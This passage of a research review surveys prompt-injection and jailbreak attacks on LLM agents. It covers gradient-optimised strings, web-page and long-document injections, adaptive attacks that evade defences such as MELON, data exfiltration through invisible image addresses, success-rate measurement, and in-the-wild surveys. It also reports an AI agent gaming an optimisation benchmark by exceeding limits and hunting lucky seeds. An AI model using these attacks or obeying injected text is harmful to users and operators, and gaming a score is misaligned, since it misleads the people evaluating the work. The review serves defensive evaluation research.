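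Gradient-based attacks on agents may be able to transfer better than the weak results of Hofer and colleagues suggest. They optimised strings on one model with four billion parameters, whereas Zou and colleagues improved transfer by optimising on several models together. They also used a fairly standard version of GCG with one computing budget, and *Claudini* has since described far better optimisers. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the closed models in the table with newer ones, which may be harder to attack.

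Injection attacks still sometimes succeed against newer agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model judged 19.6% of the attacks successful on average, with rates for individual tested models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Automatic checks gave an average of 15.4%. These averages don't isolate optimised strings, so they provide little evidence on whether strings optimised on an open model would transfer.

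### Strings optimised for web pages

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) got much higher success rates from GCG in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility Tree*. Their agent used Llama 3.1 8B to operate a web browser. At each step, software turns the page into a simplified text outline that numbers every element, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking the element with a given number. The attacker controls some text on the page, such as an advertisement or a comment.

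One trial used the attacker's exact action as the target output. For each of five real websites, the researchers optimised one string on 25 user instructions and tested it on 200 others. The agent carried out the attacker's action in at least 83% of cases on every site. It sometimes wrote double quotation marks where the target had single ones, but the software accepted them.

These tool calls were very different from the exact calls that made poor targets, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A click on a numbered element takes only a few tokens, and it was the same for every instruction. The attacker also knew the page, so most of the text around the string was the same in testing as in the search. The agent needed to take only one action, whereas some goals in AgentDojo require several. The results depend on those details staying fixed. If the page changed and its elements got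 new numbers, the same click could land on something harmless.

The attack did worse on new pages. Johnson and colleagues optimised a string on eight login pages to make the agent send the user's name and password to an outsider, as a malicious browser extension might. The string obtained both on seven of those eight pages but on only three of eleven new ones, though it obtained at least one of the two on six of the eleven. With so few pages, the true rate of obtaining both on new pages could be from about 6% to 61%. Both this study and Hofer and colleagues' found that GCG strings lose much of their effect in contexts they were not optimised for.

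They also agree on transfer. Strings optimized on Llama 3.1 did not work on Mistral or Llama 2. The Llama 2 result shows that strings don't always transfer within a model family, although Llama 2 is a generation older than Llama 3.1, while the Qwen models all belonged to the same generation.

Some injections failed when the user's instruction had one obvious correct action, such as clicking a logo, which the agent tended to take. Others failed when the agent began by reasoning about the goal, as its instructions suggested, and never got to the attacker's action.

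Time was a smaller obstacle. Optimising a string for a single page and instruction took several hours with GCG's usual settings and less than three hours with 128 candidates per step. If the search started from text that already contained the target action, it reliably finished within an hour, and sometimes within ten minutes. Using longer strings did not speed up the search. These searches ran until they found a working string, whereas Hofer and colleagues ran theirs for a fixed number of steps.

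### Long documents

A real agent may read far more text than AgentDojo supplies. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) placed injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Across four tasks, the attacker tried to make the model give a scientific paper a high score, judge a job applicant "qualified", include a chosen link in the summary of an email thread, or approve a change to a program. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 synthetic documents per task. "False authority" is a hand-written message that claims to come from someone in charge, such as a conference organiser.

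| Task | Plain instruction | False authority | Universal GCG | GCG, one string per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Job application | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 21% | 70% | 71% | 81% |
| Code review | 34% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

The table only weakly supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that optimisation is strictly stronger than hand-written injection. Universal GCG was no better than the false-authority injection on three tasks and one point better on the fourth. Optimising a separate string for each document added 11 points on emails and five on code, but with 100 documents the margins of error overlap. On two tasks, a plain instruction already worked every time.

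These results agree with AgentDojo's in that good wording matched or beat token search. The success rates are far higher because the tasks are easier. The model handles each document in one call and uses no tools. A verdict needs only a word or a number, and the attacker already knows what the user will ask, since papers are submitted for review. The email task is the most like a tool call because the model must reproduce a particular link, and every attack in the table had its lowest success rate on that task.

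A lower demand probably also explains much of the difference between closed models. False authority succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% without an injection. On the older GPT-5, TAP got the agent to complete the attacker's action in fewer than 5% of runs.

Liu and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded more often when the model received a full paper than when it received only the abstract of the same paper. Without a defence, the success rate rose from 92% to 98%. The extra text also made the defences less effective. Against a version of Llama that its developers had trained to ignore injections, the success rate rose from 0% to 78%.

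Placement made a larger difference in some tasks. Injections succeeded 53% of the time at the start of a code change and 87% of the time at the end. Debenedetti and colleagues had also found that injections worked best near the end of a tool's output. The tests of length and placement used hand-written text, which means the same thing wherever it appears. GCG strings are more sensitive to the text around them, so a string optimised for a short email could still fail inside a long thread.

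## Measuring what an attacker can reliably force

Hofer and colleagues found that the universal TAP attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of runs and at least once on 30% of task pairs. The first figure is closer to what an attacker gets from planting one injection once, and the second to what an attacker gets from many tries at the same task. Readers often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that papers frequently define the success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code.

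### Repeated attempts

Success@N is the share of cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{Success@}N=1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. An attack that looks weak in a single-attempt test can still be good enough for a jailbreaker who can keep trying.

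The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from failed attacks. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 attempts and none succeeds. A true success rate of 5.8% would produce this result 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test only rules out rates above about 6%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

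Real attempts are rarely independent. If the model always picks the most probable token, sending the same string again produces the same reply. Strings from one search tend to share weaknesses, and a service may block an account after a few suspicious messages. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

Requests also differ in how easily they succeed. The 5% could be an average over one request in 20 that always works and 19 that never do, in which case 20 attempts at each request still succeed on only 5% of them. If $\theta$ is the chance of success per attempt on a particular request, and attempts on that request are independent, then

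$$\text{Success@}N=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\theta)^N\bigr].$$

This is never higher than the figure from the simple formula with the average chance as $p$.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between zero and one. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and for large N it gives

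$$\text{Success@}N\approx1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never succeed, so extra attempts help slowly. In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 4, which makes the average chance per attempt 9%. The Beta model then gives 52% success after 20 attempts, where the simple formula would give 85%. After 1,000 attempts it gives 89%, where the simple formula would give practically 100%.

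Because attacks differ in $\alpha$, their ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the request had a lower success rate at first than a more sophisticated attack, but overtook it by the 15th attempt. Feng and colleagues could predict success after 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive estimate. However, the Beta model assumes that every request has some chance of success, so it predicts that every request will succeed given enough attempts. That may be false if the language model never answers some requests.

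An attacker who plants prompt injections usually gets one attempt per victim but can target many victims. If each email has a 5% chance of success, 20 emails produce one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If all 20 victims use the same assistant, the outcomes are linked, so the attacker is more likely to get either several successes or none.

### Attacks with unequal budgets

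Comparing attacks means little if one had more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, where an attack that only changes how the software samples replies succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG succeeded on 31%. The sampling attack generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG generated only one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

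Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the sampling attack with 49 replies per request at each setting. The success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. The share of requests with at least one success still rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and over 49 attempts, a small chance per reply makes at least one success likely.

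They also measured how often an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. When they sampled 50 replies to each unmodified request at a high temperature, the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat gave at least one reply that counted as harmful for 83% of requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which inflates both figures. Even so, a new jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should have to outperform 50 repetitions of the unmodified request.

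Optimised attacks often suffer from the opposite problem. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that most of them spend nearly all their computation on the search and then test one reply. Generating that reply takes less than 0.01% of GCG's budget. They instead let the attacker divide a fixed budget $B$ between search and sampling:

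$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\text{search}}+n_t\,C_t^{\text{sample}}\right)\le B.$$

Here $T$ is the number of search steps and $n_t$ is the number of replies sampled after step $t$. On four open models, moving computation from search to sampling raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. In some cases it matched the old success rate with a hundredth of the computation. Many of the searches barely changed how harmful the replies were, which suggests that some attacks succeed more because of the number of replies sampled than because of the string.

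A jailbreaker can read many replies and keep the best. An agent that reads an injection usually acts on its first reply, so the single-attempt success rate is a better measure of the threat from prompt injection.

An attempt can also mean a restart, in which the attacker runs the search again from a different random string. Restarts matter because results vary widely between searches, as they did in Yang and colleagues' three baseline runs. But each GCG restart requires another 256,000 model evaluations, while sampling another reply takes a single generation. Two attacks with the same N can therefore require very different amounts of computation.

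### Errors in judging success

Even a test for an exact phrase can be lenient. *OET* (Pan, Liu and Xiao, 2025), a toolkit for evaluating optimised injections, attacked each example five times and looked for the phrase "sql injection" in the response. A reply that warned the user about SQL injection would therefore count as a successful attack. If one match in five attempts was enough, a reported success rate of 95% requires only a 45% chance per attempt.

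Answers to harmful requests can take any wording, so evaluators usually have another language model judge them. Suppose the true success rate is $q$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes, and it wrongly passes a share $f$ of the failures. The expected reported rate is

$$tq+f(1-q).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first model and counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second model, the measured rate is 46%. Judges' error rates do differ between models in practice. In an earlier study, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular style of safe answer for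 compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

Repeated sampling makes false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 20 harmless replies 64% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured automatic judges' errors with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label the replies that one judge flagged as harmful. The labellers apparently agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its counts and its description of the scores support this reading.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

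The coin flip in the title refers to the judges' accuracy on hard cases. The set left out every reply that the first judge labelled safe, mostly plain refusals that any judge would probably get right. Judges are therefore much more accurate over all replies, but the replies they flag are the ones counted as successful attacks. The labellers also used a lenient standard for harm, counting a reply as harmful if the model was willing to help, even when its instructions wouldn't work.

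Multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, corrects for replies the judge wrongly flagged. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because when all the others were wrong, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Collecting several flagged replies per request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more.

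These errors also cast doubt on some of the gain from sampling that Beyer and colleagues reported, because their study scored replies with StrongREJECT, the judge whose verdicts the human labellers often rejected.

An attack can also work on the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that optimised text with long suffixes can greatly inflate judges' scores, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and the judging prompt.

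Checking actions with code, as Hofer and colleagues did, avoids most of this, but code can also give wrong verdicts. In a human competition that used AgentDojo, the organisers found some and had people decide appeals.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A success rate measured against a defended model depends on whether the attacker took the defence into account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 37 papers on injection attacks that appeared up to October 2025. Fourteen used some form of optimisation, but researchers still tested defences mainly on fixed templates written by hand. Wang and colleagues say this creates a "false sense of security".

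They found a related flaw in the tasks. Most benchmarks give the agent complete instructions in the user's request, so a defence can score well by preventing outside text from influencing the agent at all. Real agents often have to act on what they read, for example when they follow a configuration file. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that require this, none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

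Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, show how much adaptive attacks can change the results. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing for each the methods they expected to work best from four families:

- **Gradients:** GCG, in its original form.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes attack text, sees the defended system's response and a score, and is trained on the results.
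- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using written feedback and a score from a second model.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table shows some results of the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed" is a hand-written template supplied with AgentDojo, and "search" is the share of cases in which the attack found a working injection within 800 queries.

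| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template in all 80 cases. Statistically, this puts the template's true success rate below about 4%. That limit does not apply to other attacks, and the search succeeded in most of the same cases when no defence was used. These rates are not comparable with the 4.7% that Hofer and colleagues reported for TAP on GPT-5, because that figure is an average over single runs.

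The MELON defence is easier to beat when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since these must have come from the text it read. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON. With a description of MELON, it found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and success rose to 95%.

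On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of the search with the best of up to several hundred people. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with sandwiching, for instance, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded.

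The attackers could query the defended system hundreds of times, and their search had access to the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger sending an email would have neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results are strong evidence against the 12 defences they tested, but not against restricting what an agent can do.

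A defence also needs to leave the agent useful. PIGuard lowered the search's success on Gemini more than the other defences in the table did, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that current gradient methods are "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work directly on text. They argue that rounding vectors to real tokens makes gradient methods brittle and that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They base this judgement more on general experience than on their own tests, since they ran GCG against only one of the 12 defences. That defence adds an optimised safety prompt to protect against jailbreaks. GCG beat it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%.

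### Better optimisers

The unreliability could come from gradients themselves or from how researchers had used them. *Claudini* supports the second explanation, because AI agents produced much better optimisers mostly by combining published methods and tuning their settings.

Its main test isolates the quality of the optimiser by using a 15-token string, with no other text, to force ten random tokens. In a jailbreak test, an attack can also improve its score by choosing a better target, avoiding refusal phrases or exploiting the judge. Random tokens rule this out because they have no meaning for the model to build on and nothing for it to refuse, and the score is the token-forcing loss. Every method had the same string length and the same budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, and the researchers removed most of the parts of older methods that were designed for jailbreaks. They also excluded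 the version that copied the target into its string.

The table shows the average loss on targets that the agents had not seen. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, had the lowest average loss of the older methods after automatic tuning.

| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | Claude's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
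| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Tuning alone improved GCG on every model, so tests with its default settings understate how effective gradient-based attacks can be. The agent's algorithm was far ahead on Qwen and Llama 3 but worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2, so no optimiser is yet the strongest test for every model.

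A low loss on random targets also doesn't guarantee a good jailbreak. RAILS, the gradient-free attack that had clearly beaten GCG at jailbreaking, came near the bottom of this ranking with an average of 13.01. The random-target test doesn't measure how well an attack chooses among finished strings, which was much of RAILS's advantage.

The new algorithms also did better on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model hardened against prompt injection. The best algorithm from each of two AI agents, Claude and Kimi, made it write "Hacked" in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method after tuning. Each case combined the user's instruction with a document that asked in plain words for that output, followed by 20 optimised tokens. By the same calculation as before, 50 successes out of 50 imply a true rate of at least 94%. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models with random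 targets, so the improvement must come from better optimisation in general. Their algorithms also beat the older ones at making a safety classifier accept harmful messages.

This attack is reliable only in a narrow sense, because the attacker had the model's weights and optimised each string with the user's instruction and the document already in place. A real attacker would have to guess the instruction, and might need to force a tool call with a correct address instead of one word. The test also fed token numbers directly to the model, and some of the strings might be split into different tokens if sent as text. Nasr and colleagues' search broke the same model without weights or gradients, and it succeeded in 96% of AgentDojo cases, where the agent had to carry out an action. *Claudini* therefore shows that gradient methods could be made stronger, but not that they are now the best choice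 for a practical attack.

The low cost may matter more than the record to people who test defences. Each run used five data-centre GPUs and an ordinary subscription, which cost $200 for Claude. But the agents depended heavily on earlier work. Claude's best loss on its training targets was 0.12 when it started from the full library of published attacks and 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. The researchers argue that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed this way.

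Automated attackers can also improve their scores by cheating. Late in one run, Claude used strings longer than the limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started new searches from its earlier solutions. This greatly reduced the loss on the training target but didn't help on new targets. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker could raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

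### What a sound evaluation reports

A reader needs the following information to work out what an attacker could reliably force:

- **The goal and the test of success.** If a model judges the replies, the report gives its error rates against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend listing these separately for each target model and each attack.
- **The attacker's access.** This includes weights, output probabilities, detector scores, the user's task and the text around the string. The report also states whether the attacker sent text or token numbers, since toolkits have made errors in converting between them.
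- **The number of attempts.** Restarts, different strings and repeated replies count separately, and the report gives both the single-attempt rate and Success@N for several values of N.
- **The computation used,** including the cost of tuning the attack and running any helper models.
- **Simple baselines with the same budget,** such as repeating the unmodified request or using an injection written by hand.
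- **The number of cases and the margin of error,** with results on requests, documents or tasks that played no part in the optimisation.
- **How the attack took the defence into account,** and how much effort went into trying to break it.
- **What the defence costs,** in false alarms, delays and ordinary tasks that the system can no longer complete.

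## What has been observed in deployed systems

In 2026, two organisations published surveys of prompt injections on public websites. Almost all the injections they found were in ordinary language, and neither organisation reported any machine-optimised strings. Optimised strings have worked on live commercial assistants, but in the best-documented case researchers made them and reported the problem to the vendors.

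### Injections found on websites

The more detailed survey is Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's monitoring data to study injections on live sites. It identified 22 techniques for building them. Some hide the text from human visitors, for example by making it transparent or adding it with a script after the page loads. Others disguise the words to get past simple filters, for example by encoding them or replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

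Unit 42 also classified the injections by the method used to try to make a model obey. The last row of the table is the remainder after the published categories.

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as false authority or urgency | 85.2% |
| Code-like syntax that pretends to end the surrounding data | 7.0% |
| The same command in several languages | 2.1% |
| A command split into pieces | 1.8% |
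| Garbled text | 1.8% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Unit 42 uses "garbled text" to mean instructions broken up with odd punctuation and fragmented phrasing, though the term could also describe the output of GCG. Even if every case in the last two rows were an optimised string, such strings would make up less than 4% of the total.

Many of the injections were pranks or protests. The most common aim (28.6%) was to make the model produce irrelevant output, and one injection was an instruction to repeat the same word five million times. Others were meant to make agents delete databases, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the site's owner. About 38% of the injections were visible on the page.

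The most elaborate case was a scam page advertising glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. It contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. The page's author hid them in many different places, presumably hoping one would get through, and labelled them in the page's code.

In April 2026, Google published a broader survey of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each. Software first searched for phrases typical of known injections. Google's Gemini model then classified the text by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most pages that matched a phrase were harmless articles and papers about prompt injection.

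The real injections included jokes, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One site tried to direct AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were especially simple. It saw little use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, although copying one takes far less skill than running an optimiser.

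Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Such tools could distribute an optimised string as easily as a handwritten one, so only one person would need the skill to make it.

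### What the surveys could miss

Google's method was badly suited to finding optimised strings. A string of word fragments would probably not contain any of the phrases in the first search, so neither Gemini nor a human reviewer would see it. Google warns that the scan might miss uncommon patterns. The scan would be more likely to catch an attack like Hofer and colleagues', which puts optimised tokens around a readable instruction, but only if the instruction used one of the listed phrases.

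Searching for improbable text instead would produce far too many false alarms. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which Shi and colleagues accepted in one test of their email filter, a scan of 2.5 billion web pages would flag 12.5 million harmless ones. The true number would probably be higher, because web pages contain more code, product numbers and foreign names than ordinary emails.

The public web may also be the wrong place to look for optimised strings. They work best when the attacker knows which model will read them and what text will surround them, which favours a message to one company's assistant over a web page that many different agents might visit. Researchers can't search private inboxes, support tickets or shared documents, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Neither survey covers jailbreaks.

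Finding an injection also doesn't show that it worked. Unit 42 had little information about which injections succeeded, so it rated their severity by what the attacker wanted. A page with instructions for an agent to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has followed them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the glasses advertisement had got past a deployed ad-checking system. The surveys therefore don't show how much harm injections have caused, whether people or programs wrote them.

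### Optimised strings on live assistants

The strongest evidence that gradient-based attacks threaten real products comes from Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*. They optimised strings on open-weight models, then tested those strings on two commercial assistants, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. They did not have the weights of the models behind these products, but assumed those models were close to the same companies' open-weight models.

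The attack targeted the user. In one example, someone looking for help with a job application finds a prompt on a sharing site and pastes it into the assistant. The prompt looks like gibberish, but it makes the assistant write a command to load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with details from the conversation in the image's address. The user's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker, while the user sees what looks like an empty reply.

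This is a much stricter demand than an agreeable opening because the model has to write a valid command and fill it with information that differs from one conversation to the next. Fu and colleagues tested their strings on 25 real conversations about jobs, visas and other applications, after replacing any redacted personal details with invented ones. They also tried an instruction written by hand. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, so conversations without a valid command count as leaking nothing.

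| Product and prompt | Valid command | Personal details leaked when valid | Personal details leaked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised | 100% | 41% | 41% |
| LeChat, written | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| ChatGLM, first optimised string | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM, second optimised string | 92% | 63% | 58% |
| ChatGLM, written | 40% | 48% | 19% |

The optimised strings produced valid commands much more reliably than the written prompt, but the contents of those commands were not consistently better. On LeChat, 70% of the items sent were personal details, compared with 80% for the written prompt. (The "nearly 80%" success rate in the paper's abstract appears to come from the open model's 79.8%.) One of the ChatGLM strings had leaked some details from the open model but never leaked anything useful from ChatGLM, even though it almost always produced a valid command, so counting valid commands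 alone would have made the attack look very effective.

Other strings, designed to extract important words from ordinary conversations, produced a valid command in 85% of 98 conversations on LeChat and 99% on ChatGLM. Each conversation had only one trial because the products limited daily use.

These results are far better than Hofer and colleagues' transfer results for agents. The attacked models were probably very similar to the ones used for the search, and the attacker's string was the user's own message, so it didn't have to compete with a different request. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also put a string in an email or web page, but their live tests used the chat interface. They also warn that transfer may fail if a product has no similar open-weight model.

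A perplexity filter should have caught these strings easily. The best LeChat string had a perplexity of 7,489 under a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 110 for the written prompt. Its success in all 25 conversations suggests that LeChat had no effective filter of this kind.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and fixed it on 13 September by no longer displaying images from outside addresses, which didn't require changing the model. The string might still make the model write the command, but the software would not load the image, so the details would stay in the conversation. Fu and colleagues first contacted ChatGLM's team on 18 September, and the team had only begun working on the problem when the paper was written.

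Meta's assistant already had a similar protection. Its software removed any web address the model generated, so Fu and colleagues couldn't use the assistant for this attack and built their own agent around Llama 3.1 70B instead.

### Why attackers might not bother

The LeChat results also show why a criminal might not use gradients. The best string took 16 hours to optimise on one GPU, starting from an edited version of another string that had taken 44 hours. The written prompt leaked about half as much data, so an attacker using it would need roughly twice as many victims to collect the same amount. Finding more victims may well be easier than running an optimiser for 60 hours.

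Users can't read what an optimised string does, whereas a prompt that openly asks for personal details to be sent to a stranger would look suspicious. This advantage matters only if a person sees the text, and on a web page an attacker can make a written injection invisible, as many of the sites in Unit 42's survey did. In trials on agents, written injections also often work better than optimised strings.

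*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues, about machine learning in general, that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined more closely, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

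In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time. A paper might therefore call an attack cheap because it needs few queries, even if setting it up takes an expert several weeks.

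The evidence in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" mostly concerns classifiers and predates the wide use of chatbots and agents. An incident database is also a weak test of the title's claim, since a victim who finds a strange piece of text may have no idea how the attacker made it. The paper's 2023 presentation gave "We cannot prove it (yet)" as the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

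The economic argument against gradient-based attacks could also weaken. In *Claudini*, inexpensive AI agents replaced much of the expert work that Apruzzese and colleagues said other papers had ignored. Google expects automation to make injection attacks cheaper. But AI agents can also write and test plain-language injections, so automation doesn't necessarily favour gradient-based ones.

### How well written attacks work on commercial models

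*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of written injections. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each participant filled a fixed gap in an email, file, web page or other outside source that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user a final reply that revealed nothing about the attack.

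Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection. Participants could see the conversation, knew which action to aim for and faced none of the separate filters that some vendors add. But the rates also include beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average.

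The most successful strategies were all written by people. Fake reasoning, which imitates the model's thoughts, had the highest success rate at 4.3%, and fake markers that seem to end one message and begin another succeeded 4.0% of the time. Geiping and colleagues' optimiser had also found strings that blurred the boundary between messages, so people can discover by hand at least some of the weaknesses that an optimiser exploits. One template, in which the attacker told the model that it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

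Dziemian and colleagues then tested 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to optimise on an open model and attack a closed one. Of the 276 attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attack that just manages to fool an easy target apparently lacks something that a harder target requires. Plain-English attacks can therefore transfer poorly to the most robust models, as gibberish does.

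Newer models can be much more resistant. The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference is due to the choice of attacks, since 344 of them had already succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again, the rest would still have succeeded about 37% of the time on that model. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would withstand people attacking it directly.

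All of these models now have successors, so the rates are better evidence about which kinds of attack work than about current products. Developers still use the competition as a test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open-weight model, lists Gray Swan's injection arena and a public bug bounty among its outside evaluations.

### Who is exposed

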